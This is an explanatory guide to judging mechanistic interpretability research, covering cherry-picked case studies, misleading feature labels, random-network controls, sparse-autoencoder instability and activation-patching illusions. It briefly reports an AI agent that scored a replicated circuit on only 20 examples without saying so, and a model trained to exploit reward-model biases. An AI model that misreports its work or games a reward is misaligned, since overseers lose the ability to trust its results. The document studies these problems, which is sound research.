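It helps when researchers give a reason for choosing a model that doesn't depend on the result, or when other groups repeat the work on other models. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published joint replications, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Several groups had rebuilt the attribution graph method and applied it to small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They reproduced many of the original findings, but the behaviours and mechanisms were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku, and in many cases they couldn't trace the important circuits because there were too many error nodes. The replications are good evidence that the method works outside Anthropic, but they don't provide a new hit rate.

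That rate would now be fairly easy to measure. By the time of the replications, people had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website. Researchers could draw a random sample and ask people who hadn't made the graphs to judge how many gave a clear explanation. The prompts would still reflect what visitors chose to try, but nobody would have picked the sample for its clarity.

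The choice of prompt matters because each graph describes a single run. The joint report calls the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. For example, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that favour years after the starting one.

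Goodfire built its graph from this one sentence and hand-picked some influential features with particularly clear or interesting interpretations. It then tested them on about 100 other starting years. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers mostly regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another affected the answer only when the war began between 1706 and 1714. Both would have looked like general "greater than" features to someone who tested only 1711.

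A reader should therefore find out how many prompts the researchers used to discover a mechanism, and how many they used to test it. *What's the plan?* (2026) used 1,050 lines from ten families of rhymes and tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It found evidence of planning across this range, which is a much firmer basis for a general claim than the single carrot example. The range included small models, which shows that whether researchers find planning depends partly on how they look for it.

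A paper's main score may be based on only some of the prompts it describes. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) checked interpretability studies by running their code. In one study, an AI agent tried to replicate earlier work on how a model predicts acronyms. The agent scored its circuit on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this in its report. Running the code on the full dataset exposed the problem.

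### What the diagram leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues mostly show what they call the "interesting" circuits. When Haiku adds two numbers, for example, many active features represent little more than the fact that the prompt involves mathematics. These features are necessary, but they don't explain how the model gets the right sum, so the researchers leave them out.

This makes the diagrams readable but harder to evaluate. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the simplified diagrams were enough to produce the behaviour, because the diagrams often omit these necessary parts. The completeness figures in the table describe pruned graphs, before anyone picked out the most noteworthy parts. A reader who sees a score beside a simple diagram should check whether it belongs to that diagram or to a much larger graph from which the diagram was simplified.

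For the Haiku study, the researchers also ran an extra round of pruning, after tagging some nodes of interest to keep. This is reasonable if they want to illustrate a mechanism they have already identified, but it means that a node's presence in the final graph is partly their decision and not independent evidence that the node was important.

Their multilingual example shows how much the choice of what to display can matter. They asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and concluded that similar circuits produced all three answers. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The overlap in active features supports their claim that the languages share many features, but the features influential enough to stay in the graphs vary considerably.

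Grouping can hide similar differences. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. A diagram that puts several features in one box labelled "say during" suggests a single general mechanism, when the model may have several specialised ones. If the researchers publish the detailed graph, readers can check whether the features in a box have enough in common to justify its label. Anthropic published interactive versions of its graphs for the Haiku study.

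### The decision to publish

Researchers who fail to find a clear mechanism often have little to publish, so nobody knows how many such attempts there have been. Useful information can also end up outside the paper. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) points to valuable discussions of published work in comments on LessWrong, an online forum, and on X. Because such comments are often hard to find later, it calls for a platform where people can store follow-up experiments and link them to the claims they test. Until such a platform exists, it helps to search for a paper's title along with its authors' names, and to check the appendix for failed attempts.

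Nobody seems to have counted how often interpretability papers report failures or use randomly chosen examples. The closest work, *Position* (2026), audited ten papers, including those on the John-and-Mary circuit and the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. It examined the assumptions behind their causal claims, not how their examples were chosen.

In a smaller check, Casper took all four papers with "interpretability" in the title from NeurIPS 2021, a major AI conference, and judged that none had evaluated its method on anything of practical value. He used a fixed rule to choose the papers, so he couldn't pick the worst ones. But four papers are too few to establish a rate, and not all interpretability papers have "interpretability" in the title.

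### Cherry-picking and existence proofs

Researchers had criticized hand-picked examples before the Haiku study. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker and colleagues (2022) surveyed research on the inner workings of neural networks and called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They found that many papers showcase individual, highly successful uses of a method, often in toy models, which are small networks trained on simple tasks. They argued that researchers should not judge methods by their best cases. If they do, the field may keep improving methods that explain simple mechanisms well but fail on complex ones. They also said that work on circuits should not present only the circuits that were easiest to interpret.

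Casper, who co-wrote the survey, applied the complaint to mechanistic interpretability. His examples included *Zoom In*, which describes several circuits in an image model. A large network contains a huge number of possible circuits, and Casper objected that Olah and colleagues had selected and explained a few without correcting for how many they could have tested.

Some invented figures show why a correction might be necessary. Suppose that researchers examine 1,000 groups of neurons, none of which forms a real circuit, and that each has a 1% chance of looking like one by accident. They should expect about ten convincing but false circuits:

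1,000 × 0.01 = 10

If researchers test 1,000 groups and publish the best three, readers will see three good-looking circuits and won't know about the other 997 groups. One standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable rate of false alarms by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false circuit below 5%, each group would have to pass a test that a false circuit passes at most 0.005% of the time.

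This formula is hard to apply to a real case study because nobody counts every pattern a researcher glances at and ignores. Casper also complained that the papers he reviewed didn't explain how the tasks were chosen, which makes the count even harder. He still thought that exploratory work should continue, and he praised Wang and colleagues for the ablation tests in their study of the John-and-Mary circuit.

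Lindsey and colleagues defend their selected examples as "existence proofs", which show that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context. If Haiku planned even one rhyme, the claim that language models never plan ahead is false, however many poems the researchers looked at first. They also compare their method to a microscope, which is useful because of the discoveries it makes possible. The discovery of cells would still count if most of the slides that day had been blurry.

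This is a good reply to the demand for random samples when the claim is only that something exists, for example that Haiku used an intermediate "Texas" step on the Dallas prompt, or that at least one language model can plan a rhyme. It is also a good reply when case studies are used to suggest ideas for further research. In their limitations section, Lindsey and colleagues make only claims about existence. They think planning in poems is probably more widespread than their examples, but say they don't intend to claim that it is.

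The reply does not address the worry about testing many hypotheses, because an example can serve as an existence proof only if the pattern it shows is real. To address that worry, Lindsey and colleagues rely on their experiments. They chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of an intervention, and tried to run the experiments only after identifying the cases they wanted to study. A pattern that looked meaningful by chance should usually fail such a test. It also helps that they expected the model to improvise in the rhyming example, so they weren't searching for planning when they found it.

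The protection isn't complete, though. Ameisen and colleagues say that they typically try an intervention at a range of layers and use the one with the greatest effect, which gives a hypothesis several chances to succeed. Lindsey and colleagues did not formally register their hypotheses in advance, but they do report a failure. Their graphs suggested that activating "unknown name" features would make Haiku decline to say which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it didn't. They describe such failures as uncommon in their case studies. A count of successful and failed experiments would be more useful, and is worth looking for in any paper that relies on interventions.

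The reply also doesn't apply to claims about how common a mechanism is, how much of a model people can understand, or how reliably a method finds problems. The last is crucial for alignment. Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan, and a doctor who relies on a scan needs to know how often it misses a tumour. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if their present methods found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only very modest evidence that it was safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed a problem.

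Some claims in the same study rest on better samples. One experiment used a version of Haiku that others at Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. A feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tested, but in only one case when they presented the same text without the conversation format. This is still a single model with an artificial flaw, but the claim that the feature is nearly always active in conversations doesn't depend on one well-chosen prompt. Readers should judge each claim in a paper by the sample behind it, instead of accepting or rejecting all of them together.

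### How critics choose their targets

Papers that expose mistakes in interpretability research are also a selected sample. Researchers have good reason to test famous results, because overturning one attracts more attention than overturning an obscure one. A study of misleading neurons in the language model BERT, covered in the next section, has become a standard warning for the field. But readers cannot estimate what share of findings are wrong from a list of such warnings, just as they cannot estimate what share of a model is understandable from a list of successful circuits.

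The "rabbit" result has become one of these targets. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested it on open models in seven experimental settings, using 444 pairs and 8,640 lines of verse. In all seven, steering took effect at one particular position, as it had in Haiku. But that position was close to the rhyming word, and the researchers found no sign of a planned word at the newline. Because the transcoders might have missed the plan, they ran another test that used no transcoder features, and it found no sign of a plan at the newline either.

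This is much more systematic than the original poem study, and the researchers report which parts of the result held up and which didn't. But the model in the original study was roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger than theirs, and there is other evidence that planning increases with model size. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at the newline. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model they tested showed a clear sign of it. The failure in small models is therefore only weak evidence that the finding about Haiku was false, though it is a good reason not to generalise from Haiku.

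It also has little bearing on the Dallas example or the rest of the Haiku study, which the researchers were not testing. To estimate how often case studies fail, someone would have to draw a sample of published findings before knowing which were doubtful, test them all, and publish the confirmations as well as the failures. For now, readers can question a critical paper as they would any other, by asking why the researchers chose this result, how many others they tried, and whether they would have published if it had held up. Readers should also look for replies. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes a dispute over a paper on randomised sparse autoencoders in which researchers defended their claims and cleared up misunderstandings on X, so someone who read only the paper would miss the exchange.

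## Test whether a neuron or feature means what its label says

The explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin relies heavily on a feature called "Texas". Researchers choose such labels after looking at text that activates a neuron or feature, usually the text that activates it most, and they increasingly ask another language model to read the text for them. If the label is wrong, the explanation may be wrong too, even if the researchers traced the connections carefully.

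A reader can check a label by asking what the neuron or feature does on different text, and by asking whether the same method would find equally convincing labels in a network that has learned nothing.

### The neurons of BERT

The usual way to label a neuron is to run the model on a collection of text, rank the sentences by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look for a theme among the top sentences. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Many neurons seemed to encode a single, simple concept.

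The researchers then looked at what the neurons responded to in other text collections. If a neuron encodes one concept, it should respond most strongly to that concept in every collection where the concept is common. But many neurons that seemed to encode one concept in one collection seemed to encode a completely different one in another. Each label looked convincing on the collection it came from, and a reader who saw only that collection could not have known that another would suggest a different label.

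Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and give two main causes. The first is the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT represents each sentence as a vector in this space and puts sentences with similar meanings close together. The sentences that activate a neuron most lie furthest out in one direction and are often close to each other, so they are likely to share a theme even if the direction itself has no simple meaning.

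The second cause is that each collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron responds to any long list. In a collection of recipes, the sentences that activate it most will be lists of ingredients, and in a collection of match reports they will be team line-ups. A researcher using the recipes will label the neuron "food", and one using the match reports will label it "football". In this example the label "long lists" would fit both collections, but the BERT neurons often did something more complex than any single label could describe.

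Bolukbasi and colleagues mostly studied individual neurons, which researchers already expect to have several meanings, but they found the same illusion in linear combinations of neurons, or directions. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is also a direction, so its label could mislead in the same way. Training an autoencoder to keep most features inactive may produce more consistent directions, but that has to be tested. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found tentative evidence that some directions keep their meaning across collections of text. A label that still fits on a second, very different collection therefore deserves more trust than one tested on only one.

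### Strong and weak activations

The top of the list can mislead even when a researcher uses only one collection. Suppose a feature is active on 2,000 sentences, at strengths between 0 and 10:

| Strength | Sentences | About bridges |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| 4 to 8 | 180 | 54 (30%) |
| Below 4 | 1,800 | 36 (2%) |

Only 110 of the 2,000 sentences (5.5%) are about bridges, but all of the top 20 are, so a researcher who reads just those 20 will call this a bridge feature. Weighting each sentence by the midpoint of its activation range (9, 6 or 2) raises the share to only about 12%.

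According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that activates when the model encounters a mention or a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic turned the feature up, the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature has something to do with the bridge, but it doesn't show that the feature is active only when the bridge is relevant.

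The LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that the Golden Gate Bridge feature represents the bridge at very high activations but questions whether the label also fits weaker ones. A commenter there explains why this matters for circuits. If a later feature combines "Golden Gate Bridge" with "positive sentiment", researchers can interpret it when the bridge feature is strongly active, but not when both inputs are weak, because nobody has worked out what weak activation of the bridge feature means.

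One suggestion in the same discussion is to ignore activations below about half of a feature's maximum. The labels would then be more accurate, but they might cover much less of what the model does, so the blogger also wanted to know how many tokens have any strongly active feature. In a case study, it helps to check how active the labelled feature was on the prompt, because a label based on activations near 10 is weak evidence of what the feature means on a prompt where it only reaches 2.

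### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain where the signal predicted what was in the photographs. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. In the same way, ten of the thousand imaginary groups of neurons in the previous section looked like circuits.

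The dead salmon was a useful test subject because everyone knew its brain was inactive. Interpretability researchers can run a similar test by randomising a network's weights, which removes everything it learned but keeps its architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) did this with BERT, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the randomised network's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe trained on them predicted this better than chance.

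A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, as it would have for the salmon. Other cases are harder because a probe on a random network can beat chance by finding real information. The network still gives each word its own consistent vector, so the probe can learn that the vector for "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. That information comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

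The researchers therefore propose comparing the trained network with many randomised copies instead of with guessing. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, a trained network that beats all of them gets 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 copies do at least as well, it gets 31/101, or about 0.31, and the result could easily have arisen without any learning. The researchers applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random copies each time.

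| What the probe predicts | Model | Layers that beat the random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | None |
| A word's part of speech | BERT | Middle layers only |
| The latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | Final layers |

The first result is the most striking because the probe had beaten guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the trained BERT. Researchers who compared the probe only with guessing could have reported that BERT represents sentiment throughout the network.

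The geography result comes from a gentler test. The researchers randomised the layers of Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, but kept the trained vectors for individual tokens. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. The model had evidently learned something about geography, but much of it was already in the token vectors.

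Failing such a test undermines the claim that the trained layers computed the information, but the information may still be present. The researchers stress this for parts of speech, where the individual tokens already provide much of what a probe needs and random layers preserve it. Readers should therefore check which parts of the network a study randomised, because randomising everything tests something different from randomising only the later layers.

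### Autoencoders trained on random networks

The same test raises doubts about sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained network with three random ones: the network before training, a version with all its weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and a similar version that kept the trained token vectors.

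They also needed a case in which labelling should fail, so they gave the trained network a new random vector for each token every time it appeared. The vectors for two occurrences of "bridge" were therefore unrelated.

Heap and colleagues took 100 random features from each autoencoder and asked a language model to write a label for each. To score a label, they gave a language model texts with marked tokens and asked it to use the label to identify the texts where the feature was active on those tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a fairer test than reading the top of a list, because it tests predictions made from the label and the features weren't chosen for their clarity.

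In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Only the version with inconsistent tokens scored close to 0.5. Standard measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilds activations were also often similar for trained and random networks. So a high average label score doesn't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

The features themselves did differ between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things, while features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

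Entropy can't replace the label score, though, because it was also high in the version with inconsistent tokens. Features there were active on many different tokens because the tokens no longer had stable vectors. A feature's breadth suggests an abstract concept only if the feature scores well on both measures.

This also explains why a high score on a random network doesn't refute a feature in a trained one. Suppose a feature in a random network is active on the word "percent", and its label is "the word percent". The label is correct and deserves its high score. Because simple features like this can easily score well, we can't use the score to judge whether a trained network's features are simple or sophisticated. But individual tokens couldn't explain a feature that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Heap and colleagues likewise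 leave open the possibility that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, and claim only that average label scores don't prove it.

### Results that pass

Some earlier comparisons favoured trained networks, including Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. This is a problem for relying on the scores, because the models that matter for safety are large.

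Other measures are better at telling a trained network from a random one. EleutherAI had trained two sets of autoencoders the same way, one on the small model SmolLM2-135M and one on a random copy of it. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared the arrangement of each set's features with a theoretical minimum of about 1. The features from the random network stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, while those from the trained network exceeded it at all ten layers tested. Because both sets of autoencoders were trained the same way, the difference must come from what the model learned. However, the evidence comes from a single pair of models and doesn't show whether any particular label is right.

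A different control keeps the trained model and randomises the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check how many an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 43%.

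They then trained ordinary autoencoders on real models and compared them with versions whose parts were wholly or partly random. The ordinary autoencoders were barely better on most tests:

| Test | Ordinary | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |

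These figures make autoencoders look worse than they are, because features in the version that came closest overall could still learn a good deal. Each feature's direction started out random but could move during training, as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for perpendicular ones. A limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was perpendicular to it at the start.

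When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58. When they instead fixed the random pattern that decides when each feature is active, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. Full training clearly helps, but the usual scores differ worryingly little between a good autoencoder and one that has barely changed from its random starting point. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

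They suggest that new designs should have to beat the random versions by a wide margin. On some tasks, ordinary features already do. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to find matching entries in different databases and collections of formal mathematics. For comparison, the researchers replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a random one of the same size that kept the same number of features active. On the biomedical tasks, the trained features beat the random ones by 0.10 to 0.13 on a ranking score with a maximum of 1. Unlike most case studies, this one also committed in advance to stop crediting the learned features if the random version came within noise of them on at least 8 of 16 comparisons.

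### Whether a second autoencoder finds the same features

An accurate label can describe a feature that another run of the same method would not have found. Training an autoencoder starts from random numbers, which are determined by a seed. If the features are the model's own concepts, training with a different seed should find mostly the same ones.

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend heavily on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They matched each feature in one with a partner in the other and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the partner's. On Llama 3 8B, only 30% of 131,000 features were shared. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and across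 nine runs about 35% of features still appeared in only one run.

Many of the unshared features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. Its partner in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.1 and was active on fragments of words. Features that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but a feature with a clear, accurate label may still not appear in another run.

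Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between autoencoders trained on GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, and the average feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred either almost always or almost never. They defined a match more loosely than Paulo and Belrose, comparing only the directions that features write. They also used a smaller model and fewer features, both of which tend to increase agreement.

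They also found that removing a group of stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about spelling and punctuation. Their labels mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features.

Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space from run to run, so they were not simply noise. But each run divided the region differently. Two people could map the same field, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Both would describe real ground, but neither person's axes would be part of the field. Similarly, an unstable feature may correspond to something real in the model without being one of the model's own units.

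In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Researchers often use rankings like this to choose features for a circuit, so they may be picking some of the least reproducible ones.

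Delisle and Tan traced the problem to a few very large activations, which put about 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction from one feature or from dozens of features that balance each other out, and each run does it differently. Removing any one of the dozens upsets the balance, which makes that feature look important. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models.

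This largely reconciles their result with that of Gerasimov and colleagues. The problem is concentrated at the very top of the ranking. Over the full set of features, Delisle and Tan also found that more important ones were slightly more likely to recur. The problem also doesn't affect every model. In Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction. But the correction didn't make whole sets of features stable. Across models, only 44% to 68% of all features were shared.

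Feature consistency also depends on the choice of autoencoder and the amount of training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that careful training can produce highly consistent features, and Paulo and Belrose found that an older design was more stable than the newer TopK. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched the larger run's after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already good at 5 million, so a researcher who checked only reconstruction would have stopped training far too early.

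In a single case study, researchers can often manage instability by training a few more autoencoders and reporting whether the features in their diagram reappear. If the "Texas" feature reappears and also behaves as a Texas feature should on other text, its label is well supported, but its effect on the model's answer still needs separate testing.

Instability is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. Paulo and Belrose point out that this approach seems to assume there is one correct list. If a third of the features in one run never appear in eight others, failing to find a deception feature in one autoencoder is weak evidence that the model has no concept of deception. A later section covers whether labelled features can detect harmful requests.

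## Test whether an intervention shows what it seems to show

An intervention is better evidence than a correlation, because a probe can find information in an activation even if nothing later in the network uses it. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped "Texas" features for "California" ones, they showed that those features could affect Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer.

But in a case study, researchers usually make the stronger claim that the model normally reaches its answer through the part they changed. An intervention can put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. The answer may then change for reasons that have little to do with how the model usually works.

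### A patch that takes another path

Early activation patching replaced whole components, such as the output of an attention head. Researchers who are looking for features often patch along a single direction instead. If v is a direction of length 1, the patch changes the activation only along v:

new activation = old activation + (p_source − p_old) × v

Here p_source and p_old measure how far the activations in the two runs extend along v. Researchers often find v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. DAS can select any direction that has this effect, whether or not the model uses that direction.

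Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show what can go wrong in a network with three hidden units. The network takes a number x, sets its hidden units to (x, 0, x), and computes:

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The first unit always matches the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it stays at zero whatever the input. Only the third unit determines the output.

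Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second combined | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The activations in the two runs have components of 5/√2 and 1/√2 along v. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times v, which raises each of the first two units by 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, has therefore activated the second, which is normally inactive. The third unit is still 1. A researcher who looked only at the output could not tell this patch from the correct one.

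Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of John-and-Mary sentences that differed in the order of the first two names, and trained two directions to make the model prefer the wrong name. One was in an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the other was in the residual stream just after that MLP. In the table, a drop of 100% means the model on average no longer prefers the right name.

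| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. Patching the whole MLP even helped the model slightly. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so for the direction learned there, they removed the part that the most important heads for the task don't read.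 This changed the direction's effect very little.

They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, which had an even stronger effect. This is the most convincing of their tests, because a random MLP can't have learned anything about the order of names. They expect such directions to exist wherever an MLP lies between two parts of a circuit that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream itself and checking how a patch produces its effect, instead of looking only at the answer.

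### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a good direction can also fail the test of removing the disconnected part. Their example is the third unit of the toy network. Raising the second unit by 1 while lowering the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so that combination is disconnected too, and the third unit's direction partly overlaps with it. Removing the overlap leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this new direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

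This result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, returns the output to 5, but the misleading direction then also gives 5. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the good direction gets. So neither version of the test can identify the misleading direction in the toy network. The evidence from GPT-2 is stronger because it also includes the whole-MLP patch and the random weights.

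Wu and colleagues also dispute the importance of the 46.7% figure. They think a patch that flips only 4.2% of answers has failed to find any relevant structure. They point out that a drop of about 50% could mean only that the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is possible in principle, but GPT-2 small typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1 here, and a 46.7% drop would leave about 6 to 1. This is a substantial change for one component, even though the model still gives the same answer.

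Their criticism of a second experiment is more persuasive. Makelov and colleagues had also found directions that changed facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Each direction may therefore only make the model return the other fact's answer. The criticism doesn't apply to the name experiment, which tested directions on new names and sentences.

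The two groups also disagree about what counts as the real mechanism. The toy network can be described as computing x − x + x, with two signals that cancel and a third that remains. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP in GPT-2 might likewise contain two real signals that cancel, but they think this unlikely, partly because the same thing would have to happen in many other MLPs. The experiment shows that changing the MLP along this direction can shift the answer, but not that GPT-2 normally uses the direction to keep track of names.

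### Effects larger than the whole

There is a simple way to spot some inflated results. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of a learned direction with that of patching the whole state at the same place. They prove that, as a first approximation, the effects add up:

effect of whole state = effect of direction + effect of everything else

A direction can therefore score higher than the whole state only if the rest of the state pushes the answer the other way. In the GPT-2 MLP, the direction scored 46.7% and the whole state scored −8%, so the rest would have to contribute about −55%.

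In one of their examples, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review and should answer "great" or "terrible". Intervening on a direction trained with DAS, in the last state before the output, moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect the network actually produces. A larger effect is therefore not necessarily a better explanation, though an excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Intervening on the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole state (140.7% compared with 123.6%).

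It is still unclear how often successful patches use the wrong path. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could disable them to see which patches had relied on them. One task was to continue phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When the pathways pushed neurons outside their normal ranges, they supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful DAS patches.

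That shows how readily DAS exploits a strong hidden pathway, but the researchers had added the pathway themselves. To look for naturally occurring ones, Liu and Chen held later neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and checked whether the patch still worked. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes depended on unusual activity. In one test of subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. But Liu and Chen had kept DAS away from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal in that test, so 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The low figures are also uncertain, because the check is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

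### Where a model stores a fact

An intervention can also work on a part of the model that has no special connection to the behaviour. The best-known example comes from research on how models recall facts.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a kind of activation patching that uses three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore an activation from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the activation carries information that helps produce the answer.

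They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts and retrieve them as the model processes the end of the name.

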